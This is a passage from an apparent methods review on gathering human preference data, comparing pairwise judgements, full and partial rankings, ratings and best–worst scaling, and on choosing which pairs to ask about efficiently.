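The second premise concerns coverage. Researchers choose which pairs to cover when they ask about pairs directly, but with a short list, coverage depends on the judges' preferences. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) sets out two conditions for estimating a population's ranking from pairwise data. Every pair must have some chance of being selected, and, after the analysis accounts for the recorded circumstances, whether an answer is missing must not depend on what the answer would have been. Choosing pairs at random guarantees the first condition, but the second can still fail, for instance if judges skip close calls.

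Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues compared ways of selecting pairs, using 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They kept one pair per person and tried to reconstruct the ranking that the full data would have given. Random pairs gave better results than the same number of pairs taken from fixed positions in each person's ranking. A complete ranking covers every pair, but a researcher who cannot afford to ask about every pair has to infer the rest from a model, as with an incomplete list.

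The third premise, that direct questions let judges express ties, holds only if a tie is one of the allowed answers, which it isn't in a forced choice. A list can also allow ties by letting judges put tied items in the same group. The need to express ties is therefore an argument against both strict lists and forced choices.

The last premise is that a judge comparing two items has less to hold in mind. Xu and colleagues cite the view that most people can rank only five to nine items at once, which counts against ranking twenty policies but not four. A judge who compares every pair of five answers also has to read each answer four times. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* cites evidence that people work more efficiently on batches of comparisons than when they produce a full ranking or pick the top item. This suggests that the best format may lie between a single pair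 and a long list.

Even if all four premises hold, pairwise comparison loses the context that a full list supplies. A judge who sees all five policies knows the range of options and can apply the same criteria throughout. If she sees them two at a time, she may decide one pair by cost and the next by fairness. If Luce's choice axiom holds, the other options don't affect her preference between two, so nothing is lost. If it fails, the two formats measure different preferences. A direct comparison is then the right way to check a claim about two items, including a pair whose order was only implied, but a list may better predict what she would choose from all the options.

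### Repairs based on the Plackett–Luce model

Statisticians have another reply, which is that nobody has to cut a list into pairs. They can calculate the probability of the partial ranking itself, provided they use the formula for the right kind of list. Suppose items A to E have strengths of 28, 7, 3, 1 and 1. If a judge saw all five, the Plackett–Luce probability that her top two are A and then B is

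28/40 × 7/12 ≈ 0.41.

If she saw only A and B, the probability that she ranks A first is 28/35, or 0.80. The results differ because the denominators include every item she could have chosen at each step. Turner and colleagues found that most of the programs they reviewed support only one of the two formulas. A researcher who enters top-two lists into a program for subset rankings assumes, perhaps without noticing, that judges never saw the items they left out.

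This assumption can distort the results considerably. In another example from Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues, three items have strengths of 14, 5 and 1, and each judge lists her top two. The middle item would beat the weakest 83.3% of the time in a direct comparison, but it ranks higher in only 55.9% of the lists that contain both. Those lists occur only when the strongest item comes last. When the middle item comes first, the weakest has to beat the strongest to take second place, which is unlikely. The middle item has a better chance of doing so when the weakest comes first. Counting the absent item as worse than the listed ones would have given the correct 83.3%, because the top two of three items determine the whole ranking. Dropping absent items, as Zhang recommends, is therefore a mistake when the judges saw all the items.

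In this example, the distortion shrinks the preference but does not reverse it. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever complete rankings follow Plackett–Luce and the record keeps the two items at certain ranks, regardless of which items they are. A researcher with enough data could still recover the order.

Researchers can also use implied pairs soundly by following a rule from *Data-driven Rank Breaking*. If they count an item's win over one lower-ranked item, they must count its wins over all lower-ranked items, with equal weight. For the list "B, A" out of five, this means using all seven pairs. More complicated lists lose some pairs. The paper's six-item example implies 13 pairs, and the rule keeps six of them. The paper's guarantee for this method assumes the Plackett–Luce model and a form of list that the researcher fixed in advance, so it does not cover judges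 who stop whenever they like.

None of these methods gets P and Q right. Under Plackett–Luce, if most judges prefer Q to P, then Q must appear in more top-two lists than P does. In the example, Q appears in none, so its best-fitting strength is zero. The formula correctly accounts for the missing ranks, but the Plackett–Luce model cannot represent a compromise item that everyone ranks third.

### Estimating the missing ranks

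Bayesian methods estimate the missing ranks along with the scores. Yi and colleagues use a version of Thurstone's model. Their algorithm repeatedly samples values for each judge's impressions of the items, consistent with that judge's list, then updates the scores to match. An item missing from a subset ranking can take any value, while one missing from a top-*k* list must fall below the listed items. The result includes a margin of error for each item's rank, which will usually be wide for items that few judges ranked.

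The method can also use facts about the items. In the orthodontic study, these facts are the only link between the nine groups. If well-aligned front teeth go with high ranks in every group, the model can compare patients whom no expert ranked together. This assumes that the measurements mean the same thing in all groups.

*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) and the software package *BayesMallows* (2019) fill in missing ranks in a similar way, but use the Mallows model. In this model, a ranking is less likely the further it is from a single central ranking. Before using the other judges' lists, *BayesMallows* treats every complete ranking that fits a judge's list as equally likely.

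These methods usually ignore why items are missing from a list. According to Yi and colleagues, this is legitimate when the pattern of omissions is equally likely under every complete ranking that fits the judge's list, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". A random subset meets this condition, and so does a request for exactly two names. The data in the P and Q example are therefore missing at random, but the lists still contain no information about how 60 of the judges compare P with Q.

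The condition can fail when judges choose how many items to list. In the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, only a third of ballots ranked all five candidates, and the rest named one, two or three. A voter who liked only one candidate may have stopped after one name, while a voter who liked several kept going. Nakamura and colleagues allow for this by letting the chance of stopping at each point depend on the voter's complete ranking. With five candidates, that requires 360 numbers, too many to estimate reliably from most datasets. They therefore assume that voters whose rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring candidates stop at similar rates. In their tests, the method outperformed existing ones when stopping depended on preference and did about as well when it did not. Nobody can check the assumption directly with real ballots, because the full rankings behind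 the short ballots are unknown.

### Repairs for unseen items and ties

Chen and colleagues correct for exposure by giving more weight to comparisons that are rarely recorded. If 80% of customers come across each of two popular wines, the chance that a customer considers both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so each recorded comparison gets a weight of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. If only 10% come across a niche wine, the chance that a customer considers it and a popular one is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, so each comparison gets a weight of 1/0.08, or 12.5. This assumes that coming across one wine does not affect the chance of coming across the other, and that the chances depend on recorded features such as price and not on the customer's taste. Chen and colleagues also have to estimate the chances from the comparisons themselves, without a log of what each customer saw. Their full method still recommended wines better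 than a ranking by popularity did, especially wines the customer had not bought before. Weighting would not help with P and Q, because the lists contain no wins for Q to give more weight to.

For tied groups, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's treatment of ties to rankings, so that several items can share any place. Xu and colleagues model "I can't decide" with a margin, so the judge picks an item only if her impression of it exceeds her impression of the other by more than a certain amount. Both models assume that ties occur because items are close. If people choose "I can't decide" because they have never heard of one of two universities, the model will wrongly pull the universities' scores together. Researchers can separate these cases using the reasons that All Our Ideas collects. The unlisted items of a top-*k* list are not necessarily close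 either, so a researcher should not enter them as a tie in such a model.

### When a list is good enough

If every judge saw every item, the researcher can check whether the lists settle a pair by counting the judges who place P above Q, including those who list P but not Q. If they are more than half of all the judges, P has a majority however the others would rank the two. In the example only 40 of the 100 judges place P above Q, so the lists don't settle the pair. Asking for a top three would have settled it, since all 100 judges would have listed Q and only 40 would have listed P above it. The implied pairs would then have matched the direct result, 60–40 for Q.

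Short lists are also adequate when only the top of the ranking matters. If a city will fund two policies and wants as many residents as possible to see one of their two favourites funded, P is a better choice than Q, and top-two lists give the city all the preference data it needs. But the same lists would lead the city to predict the wrong winner in a referendum between P and Q.

If the count leaves an important pair undecided, the researcher can ask about that pair directly, questioning only the judges whose lists do not settle it. In the example, this takes 60 questions, while asking every judge about all ten pairs would take 1,000.

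## What experiments comparing the formats have found

The case for direct pairs over short lists has so far rested on what each format can record. Experiments can test whether people also answer more consistently when they compare two items, but most of them compare pairs with ratings. Pairs could produce more consistent answers than ratings without doing better than rankings, because rankings also avoid most of the problems that response styles cause in ratings.

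### Pairs against ratings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of pairs with ratings. It used Chinese paintings in three categories, each judged by five specialists from fine-arts academies. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and coloration. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category.

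The researchers then turned each specialist's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The average *W* was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. The rankings from pairs also better matched the judgment of experts who had sorted paintings into high, medium and low quality through discussion. Given one painting from each tier, the rankings from pairs put the three in the experts' order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the rankings from ratings.

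The pairs took about 108 hours of the specialists' time and the ratings about 7. Some of the extra agreement comes from the extra answers, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons and one careless answer hardly moved it, while a careless rating could move it past every painting with the neighbouring grade. Comparing single answers is fairer. Zhao and colleagues did this by working out which painting each specialist's ratings favoured in each of the 612 pairs and comparing these implied choices with the direct ones. All five specialists gave the same answer for 42.4% of the direct pairs and 28.7% of the implied ones. The gap was narrower on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, which was 0.373 for the direct pairs and 0.306 for the implied ones.

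Even this gap may be partly due to the order of the tasks, because the specialists always rated the paintings first and so knew them better by the time they compared them. The two formats also barely differed on one measure, the average Kendall's tau between two specialists' rankings, which was 0.552 with pairs and 0.532 with ratings.

A researcher with a fixed budget might do better to hire several people to give ratings than one person to compare pairs. One specialist needed about seven hours for the pairs and half an hour for the ratings. A ranking based on one specialist's pairs had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five specialists' pairs. Three specialists' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five specialists' ratings. The 0.91 is somewhat inflated because those three specialists also contributed to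 the full ranking, but the agreement is still high for so little rating time.

### Seeing two items and choosing between them

A pairwise question differs from a rating in showing the judge two items at once and in asking for a choice instead of a grade. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators judged machine translations of news articles in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two translations, with "about the same" as an option. The same three translators judged each passage in all three ways.

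The table gives the results. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
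| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Asking translators to choose the better translation raised agreement by only 0.02 in one language pair and 0.005 in the other. Agreement rose more when translators saw both translations together and marked the errors in each, which also made their marking more consistent between the two. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together.

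The translators' consistency also rose, from 27% to 47%, for translations that they never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that judging translations side by side gave them a clearer idea of what counts as an error. But the one-at-a-time judgements date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024, so the translators' extra year of experience could also explain this rise and some of the other gains.

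In this experiment, making a plain choice took less than half as much time as marking errors, and it ranked every pair of Chinese-to-English systems in the same order. It reversed one English-to-German pair, but the difference between those two systems was not statistically significant.

Other experiments suggest that the time saved depends on what the comparison replaces. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria, took 4.73. Comparisons save less time when the alternative is a quick grade. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which compared formats for judging computer-generated gestures, found that pairs were about six seconds faster per page. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparisons, though with only eight participants it could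 have missed a modest one. These times are per question, and a format with quick questions can still be the slowest way to build a dataset, as the painting experiment shows.

In the gesture study, the order from ratings also had a correlation of 0.46 with the order from pairs. The paper describes this as a high degree of similarity, which seems generous. Random error in both formats would lower the correlation, but a figure of this size could also mean that the two formats measured different things.

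### Do the gains come from comparing or from pooling?

Studies of pairwise judgement usually combine answers from many people, whereas a single examiner typically marks an essay. An improvement that comes from the number of judges can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the comparison. *Rank ordering versus marking*, a report by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes a test of this by Benton and Gallacher.

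Benton and Gallacher used marks that 17 examiners had given to school English essays to imitate a real pairwise study of the same essays. For each pair that a judge had compared, they looked up one examiner's marks and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner. They used a different examiner for each judge, so the imitation also drew on many people. The scores derived from the examiners' marks in this way predicted the students' results on related tests at least as well as the scores from the judges' direct comparisons.

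Pairs deduced from careful marks were no worse than direct comparisons. Of the findings here, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that direct judgements are better simply because they are direct. Comparing also took longer overall. Each comparison took half as long as marking an essay, but the judges had to see each essay about 14 times, which added up to 23.5 minutes per essay. Having two examiners mark each essay took 14 minutes and predicted the other results about equally well.

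The finding has limits as a guide to preferences. Examiners share a mark scheme, use a fairly fine scale, and try to assess the same quality. People who rate chatbot replies often have none of these advantages. Every examiner in the data had also marked every essay, so no implied pair depended on an item being missing from a list.

### Ranking against best–worst scaling

*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) found that people's answers were less consistent with ranking than with best–worst scaling when they repeated the task within a few minutes. In the online study, 101 people twice ranked ten life values, such as security, tradition and achievement, by importance. Another 100 people twice did best–worst scaling on the same values, picking the most and least important from each of 11 sets of five or six. The average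 Kendall's tau between a person's first and second orders was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best–worst scaling.

These averages understate the reliability of both formats because the researchers changed the wording between the two occasions for about a third of the people in the first two groups. "Hedonism", for example, became "pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent". The table separates the results for changed and unchanged wording.

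| Tasks | Same wording | Changed wording | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking twice | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Best–worst scaling twice | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

With the wording held constant, best–worst scaling was ahead of ranking by 0.27. Changing the wording lowered the result by 0.24 in the ranking group and 0.41 in the best–worst group. How researchers describe the items may therefore matter more than which format they choose.

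Best–worst scaling also collected more answers. The 11 sets imply 87 pairwise preferences, counting repeats, while a ranking of ten values implies 45. The best–worst group took 8.6 minutes on average and the ranking group 4.6. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how much averaging several measurements improves reliability, suggests that averaging two rankings would raise tau from 0.55 to about 0.7. The formula is only approximate for Kendall's tau, but by this estimate the larger number of answers could explain roughly half the gap.

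Ties help explain the rest. People's best–worst answers produced only about seven different scores for the ten values, so some values tied. The calculation of tau leaves out any pair that ties on both occasions. People who ranked the values had to order every pair, and their tau fell if they reversed a pair the second time. Most of the instability was in the middle, where the value in sixth place changed in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. The ties were accurate if people were indifferent among the middle values, but if people had weak preferences among them, some of best–worst scaling's consistency came from not recording those preferences.

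If 0.55 and 0.82 were accurate measures of the two formats' reliability, agreement between the formats should be at most about 0.67, the square root of their product. It was 0.75 among people who did one task of each kind with the same wording. The square-root rule is another approximation for tau, but the result suggests that people in the first group ranked less carefully than others would have. Liang and colleagues have good evidence that best–worst scaling is more repeatable, though its advantage would probably be smaller than the headline figures if participants were equally careful and spent equal time on each format.

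The group averages came out in nearly the same order in both formats. The same five values ranked highest, in the same order, and the same two ranked lowest. Only tradition and hedonism swapped places.

### Pairs against rankings

In *The measurement of values*, Feather compared rankings with both ratings and pairs among 382 psychology students and similarly found that the procedure had little effect on the average order of the values. A complete ranking may be good enough if a researcher only wants to know how a large group orders a set of items on average. But averages can hide a lot of inconsistency in individual answers, and those answers matter when the aim is to predict one person's preferences.

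*Comparison of Rank-Order and Paired-Comparison Methods for Measuring Value Systems* (1968) tested individuals' reliability by having 30 students judge 18 "terminal" values (goals in life) and 18 "instrumental" values (ways of behaving) twice, five weeks apart. Paired comparisons were more reliable than rankings for the terminal values but not for the instrumental ones. The second result is surprising, because comparing every pair of 18 values takes 153 questions. With only 30 students, though, neither result is very secure.

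Holmes, Black and Morin ran the most informative experiment of this kind. For each of three history exam questions, 12 to 15 examiners judged 60 students' answers by both ranking and pairwise comparison. When ranking, each examiner put all 60 answers in a single order, using six or seven sample answers as reference points along the scale. When comparing, each examiner saw 60 random pairs and chose the better answer in each. Half the examiners ranked first and half compared first, which avoids the problem of order in the painting experiment.

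The two formats produced very similar final orders, which also matched the order from ordinary marking. Individual examiners, however, agreed only moderately. The average correlation between two examiners' rankings was between 0.50 and 0.57, depending on the question, compared with 0.52 to 0.54 for ordinary marks. Ranking therefore gave no clear improvement over ordinary marking, which is another reason not to assume that every comparative format is more reliable than every rating scale.

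For the pairs, Holmes and colleagues report a reliability of 0.87 to 0.88, meaning that nearly nine-tenths of the variation in the final scores reflected real differences between answers rather than error. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.50 to 0.57 for rankings, because it describes scores based on all the examiners together, while the rankings figure describes two individuals. Each examiner had judged only 60 of more than 2,000 possible pairs, too few to work out a separate order for each person.

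The Spearman–Brown formula allows a fairer comparison by estimating the reliability of several rankings averaged together. If two examiners' rankings correlate at 0.50 to 0.57, the average of 12 to 15 such rankings should have a reliability of about 0.92 to 0.95, which is higher than the figure for pairs. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different statistical methods, but it does not support the idea that pairs are more reliable than complete rankings. Ranking took about as long as ordinary marking, while the pairwise task took much longer. Holmes and colleagues found signs that fewer pairs would have predicted other results equally well and taken about as long as ranking.

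These examiners had unusual help: a day of training, a diagram of what makes a good answer, and the sample answers. Someone sorting 60 unfamiliar texts without this help may do much worse, so the result for trained examiners is weak evidence of how well that person would do.

### Ranking with distances

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in 2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues go further and recommend lists over pairs for some purposes. Their 360 participants worked with a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. In each round, the participant judged new versions, and the program used those judgements to choose the next ones.

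Each participant used one of six formats:

- rating one version
- rating several versions
- choosing between two versions, with ties allowed
- ranking several versions without ties
- ranking several versions with ties
- ranking with distances, by dragging versions into slots on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent"

There were 30 people for each format in each task. All could answer "I don't know".

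The paper recommends ranking with distances when a researcher can ask only a limited number of questions. This format's advantage over choosing between two versions is clearest for photographs. People who ranked photographs with distances rated the clarity of their own feedback at 83 out of 100, compared with 69 for people who chose between two. They also answered "I don't know" less often, and the program's estimate of how much they liked its results was higher.

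The evidence from the news summaries is much weaker. Clarity scores did not differ significantly. According to the paper's text, ranking with distances again led to a higher estimate of how much people liked the results, but its table of statistics shows a significantly higher estimate for the choice between two. This estimate is a doubtful measure in any case, because the program calculates it from the answers each format supplies. A format could score higher because of how the program processes its answers, even if users liked the results no better.

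Most other measures show little difference between the two formats. People were about equally satisfied with the final result in both tasks, and ranking with distances did not significantly reduce the number of rounds. The researchers also used four scores to measure how much the summaries' wording overlapped with that of a summary written by a person, and took five measurements of changes in the photographs. None of these nine measures differed significantly between the formats, although the length of the summaries did. With 30 people in each group, a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. Ranking took longer per round, and Ou and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison when speed matters most.

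Showing people more versions was not enough by itself, since ordinary ranking with ties did not clearly improve the program's performance over choosing between two. Unlike ordinary ranking, the recommended format records how good each version is, so it is partly a rating. Zhao and colleagues also combined comparisons with ratings, using pairs to put the paintings in order and then the ratings on which the specialists most agreed to set the scale. Both studies support collecting some ratings alongside comparisons when a researcher needs to know how good the items are as well as which is better.

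### Untested incomplete lists

In every experiment described so far that used rankings, people sorted all the items in front of them, so none of the experiments tested whether people give better answers when comparing pairs directly than when naming a top five out of twenty. The argument against incomplete lists is therefore still that they omit information, as in the example of policies P and Q. If anything, the examiners' results suggest that the problem is cutting a ranking short rather than ranking itself.

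In the experiment on life values, people repeated their first choice more often than their sixth, which suggests that cutting the list very short keeps the ranks people report most consistently. But a top five out of ten ends where rankings are least stable. A person may rank a value fifth on one occasion and sixth on the next, which drops it from the list. This matters more than an ordinary swap of neighbours, because the data no longer show how that value compares with the other four unlisted ones.

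A direct test would have the same people rank a short list and judge pairs, and repeat both tasks. It would need to compare the formats after equal time, since otherwise the one that collects more answers has an advantage. It would also need to account for judges becoming familiar with the items. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had 15 examiners rank essays and compare them in pairs, using a different set of 150 essays for each format so that examiners would not speed up on essays they had already read. This makes the timings fairer, but differences between the two sets could affect the results. Using the same items in both formats, with half the judges starting with each, would show where a judge's ranking contradicts their pairwise judgements. Repeating both tasks would show how many of those contradictions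 are only the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

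## Choosing a format and deciding which pairs to ask about

No format performed best in every experiment, so the choice depends mainly on what the data are for, how many items there are, how long each takes to read and how many judges are available.

### Matching the format to the study

| What the researcher wants | A sensible format |
|---|---|
| The best item, or the best few | Quick ratings of everything, then pairs among the leaders |
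| A complete order | Complete rankings if there are few items, otherwise pairs or small rankings that link all of them |
| Distances between items | Many judgements of pairs close enough to trade wins, plus some ratings |
| Labels for particular pairs | Direct pairwise judgements of those pairs, with several judges for each |

For finding the best few items, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* recommends starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to separate promising items from weak ones, then using comparisons to put the promising ones in order. In simulations, its method for combining ratings and comparisons did better than existing methods. The researcher also has to decide how to judge mistakes. If picking the fourth-best item instead of the third counts as failure, the researcher has to tell the two apart however close they are. If a mistake is judged only by how much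 worse the chosen item is, the researcher can stop collecting data once the remaining contenders are nearly equal.

Distances are harder to measure than order. If A beats B every time, the results show that A is better but not by how much. Ratings help to set the scale. When Zhao and colleagues added them to the specialists' comparisons of paintings, two ways of calculating scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without the ratings. Some of that reduction was inevitable, because the ratings pulled both sets of scores towards the same values.

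Reading time can matter more than the number of questions. Suppose 20 policy proposals take three minutes each to read. A judge who ranks them all needs an hour to read them, plus time to sort them. If she has to reread both proposals for every comparison, comparing all 190 pairs could take 380 readings, or 19 hours. Ratings or rankings therefore suit long texts better. One-line slogans take little time to reread, so the case for pairs is stronger, because the judge doesn't have to keep 20 items in mind.

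Pairs are easy to divide among many judges. Twenty items make 190 pairs, which nineteen people can cover by judging ten each, but ten answers are too few to determine how any one person would rank all 20 items. A study of individual preferences therefore needs longer sessions or fewer items.

Judges can also narrow down the items they compare. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, surveyed 3,510 US professors about where they would like to publish. The answers covered 8,044 journals and conferences, which form more than 32 million pairs. Each professor said yes or no to 20 suggestions, could add others, and then compared only the chosen ones. This spares people from judging journals they don't know, but only people who would like to publish in a journal ever compare it with others, so those who rejected it never count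 against it. The lists in the example of policies P and Q have a similar weakness.

### The cost of asking about every pair

The number of pairs among *n* items is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which roughly quadruples when *n* doubles. At 30 seconds a pair, the 190 pairs among 20 items take about an hour and a half, and the 1,225 among 50 items take more than ten hours.

Choosing pairs well can reduce the number of questions only so far. Twenty items can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and a yes–no answer isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orders. No method can therefore guarantee a complete order of 20 items in fewer than 62 questions, or of 50 items in fewer than 215. These figures assume that every answer is correct, so real studies need extra questions to catch mistakes.

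### Random pairs

The simplest way to ask fewer questions is to draw pairs at random, making sure that they link all the items. Nineteen pairs can link 20 items in a chain, but one wrong answer in the middle could then put ten items on the wrong side of the other ten, so each item should be compared with several others. Random selection doesn't depend on anyone's answers, so the researcher can send out all the questions at once. The main drawback is that many pairs will contain items of very different quality, so the answer is predictable.

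Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, studied how many random pairs are enough. They took 41 Twitter conversations about climate change and had two people judge each of the 820 pairs, choosing the conversation with more disagreement. They then recalculated the scores from random subsets of the answers. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items. Going from 40 items to 80 takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons at that rate, compared with about four times as many if every pair is judged. Accuracy meant sorting conversations into more and less controversial ones, which is easier than putting them all in order. They recommend a small pilot study to estimate the number for a new task.

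Zhao and colleagues asked each specialist about 612 of the 1,225 pairs in a category, which saved roughly seven hours per person. To check that half the pairs were enough, they had an AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judge all 1,225. They then ranked the paintings using all of the model's answers, and again using random subsets of those answers. The ranking from 612 pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all 1,225.

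This figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because it describes only the model's answers. The specialists never judged the other half of the pairs. The smaller set of answers is also part of the larger one, so the two rankings would have had a correlation of about 0.7 even if the model had answered at random. Still, 0.986 is far above that, and the correlation levelled off well before 612 pairs, so half was probably more than enough for the overall order. The researchers kept the larger number to help separate paintings of similar quality. Their design also linked the paintings well, since any two that were never compared directly had at least one opponent in common.

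### Sorting with a judge

Sorting algorithms put a list in order by comparing two entries at a time, and they skip any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, used one to choose which pairs to ask people about. Two technicians judged which of two brain scans was more blurred by the patient's movement, and they could answer "no difference".

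| Scans | All pairs | Minimum to guarantee an order from yes–no answers | Questions the sorting method asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 108 | 105 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 215 | 206 and 211 |
| 70 | 2,415 | 333 | 310 |

The method could finish below the minimum number of questions because technicians had a third possible answer, "no difference". The more experienced technician took 10.6 minutes to sort 50 scans and 25.1 minutes to compare all 1,225 pairs. Sorting reduced the time by less than it reduced the number of questions because this technician spent 3.2 seconds on each pair when sorting, but only 1.2 seconds when comparing every pair.

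The technicians agreed slightly more with sorting, at 0.77 compared with 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Jang and colleagues suggest that less fatigue may have led to more careful answers. Another possible reason is that this algorithm leaves tied scans in their starting order, so if both technicians started from the same order, their ties would have produced agreement unrelated to their judgements. With only two people, the result is tentative.

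Like ranking, sorting can't reveal circular preferences. It also collects no extra answers that could correct a mistake. If a judge wrongly places A above B, the algorithm may use that answer to place several other items without asking about them. Sorting works best for one careful judge who needs a complete order and finds most comparisons easy.

### Winners against winners, and close pairs

A knockout tournament finds a winner among 16 items in 15 comparisons. But if the best item has an 80% chance of winning each comparison, it has only a 41% chance of winning all four rounds. *PARWiS* is an algorithm for finding a winner from very few comparisons. According to a 2026 paper on it, the algorithm first makes just enough comparisons to link the items, then repeatedly chooses the pair whose result could change the ranking most.

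Knockouts are a poor way to get a complete order because items that lose early are rarely compared. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated judges comparing 8, 16 or 32 sounds. Repeated knockouts did no better than random pairs and sometimes did worse. The most accurate rankings came from a method that pairs sounds with similar scores but includes every sound in each round. A Bayesian method, which calculates the pair expected to add the most information, gave the most robust scores overall. But it sometimes did worse than simpler methods when judges made many errors, probably because the errors distorted its calculations.

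The survey of professors combined several of these ideas. It paired each person's chosen journals at random, then matched winners with winners and losers with losers. Finally, it paired any journal with fewer than three comparisons with its nearest neighbour in the ranking so far. People answered 46 questions on average. About 300 of them then compared every pair on their list, so Van Buskirk and colleagues could test the method. Rankings built from the answers in their original order approached the final ranking faster than rankings built from the same answers in random order. People willing to answer every question may have clearer preferences than most, so the method might work less well for others.

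Adaptive designs, which choose each question based on earlier answers, don't always greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared one with counting wins in pairs chosen in advance, using 8 to 256 comparisons, and found almost the same accuracy. The adaptive method took longer because it had to wait for answers before choosing more questions.

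Adaptive pairing can also make scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose two equally good essays are first compared with different essays, and one wins by luck while the other loses. The algorithm then gives them different opponents again, so they may never be compared with each other, and scale separation reliability treats the gap between their scores as real. According to Kinnear, Jones and Davies in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, this is one of two reliability measures in wide use. The other, split-halves reliability, compares scores from two groups of judges. It is safer if the algorithm chooses pairs separately for each group.

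### Ranking small groups

Judges can rank small groups of items instead of comparing pairs, provided that the groups overlap or change from round to round. For example, a researcher could divide 20 policies into five groups of four, have judges rank each group, and repeat this twice with new groups so that no two policies share a group more than once. The 15 rankings would cover 90 different pairs and require 60 policy readings, while asking about the same pairs directly would require 180.

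*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, December 2025) tested this approach in simulations with 1,000 imaginary texts that differed in how biased they were. It counted ranking ten texts as the same amount of work as making five comparisons, because both require reading ten texts. It also tested "tail pruning", which stops asking about the highest- and lowest-ranked texts after a few rounds. The table shows how closely each method's order matched the true one.

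| Method | Cost in comparisons | Correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| 24 rounds of pairs, with tail pruning after round 8 | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| 3 rounds of ranking groups of ten | 1,500 | 0.93 |

Haak and Schaer chose the best method using a score that they say gives slightly more weight to accuracy than to cost, but their formula gives cost 60% of the weight. This doesn't change the result in the table, because ranking groups of ten had both the lowest cost and the highest accuracy. Tail pruning saves effort by ignoring the extremes, so it is a bad choice for finding the best item.

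The estimate covers reading but not the extra effort of sorting ten texts, and people may make more mistakes in a long list than in a pair. The researchers tested the result on real news sentences, but with a language model as the judge. Three rounds of group rankings matched experts' labels of "biased" or "unbiased" 78.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for 24 rounds of pairs. For human judges, groups of four or five are a more cautious choice. The 90 implied pairs in the policy example would contain less information than 90 separate answers.

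### More pairs or more judges per pair

If the aim is an overall order, it usually makes sense to cover more pairs before asking more people about the same ones, because each new pair also helps place other items. If the aim is to label particular pairs, each pair needs several judges, and close pairs need many. If 80% of a population prefers P to Q, a majority of five randomly chosen judges will favour P 94% of the time. If only 60% prefers P, this falls to 68%.

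For some purposes, even an unlimited number of judges is not enough if each answers only once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider the problem of finding which item gives people more satisfaction on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and choose it 88% of the time, while the other 40% prefer B more strongly and choose it 98% of the time. With one vote each, A wins about 54% of the votes. But on the Bradley–Terry scale, each person in the first group favours A by 2 points and each person in the second favours B by 4, so B is ahead on average. A population in which everyone slightly preferred A could produce the same 54%, so collecting more single votes would not show which item is ahead on average.

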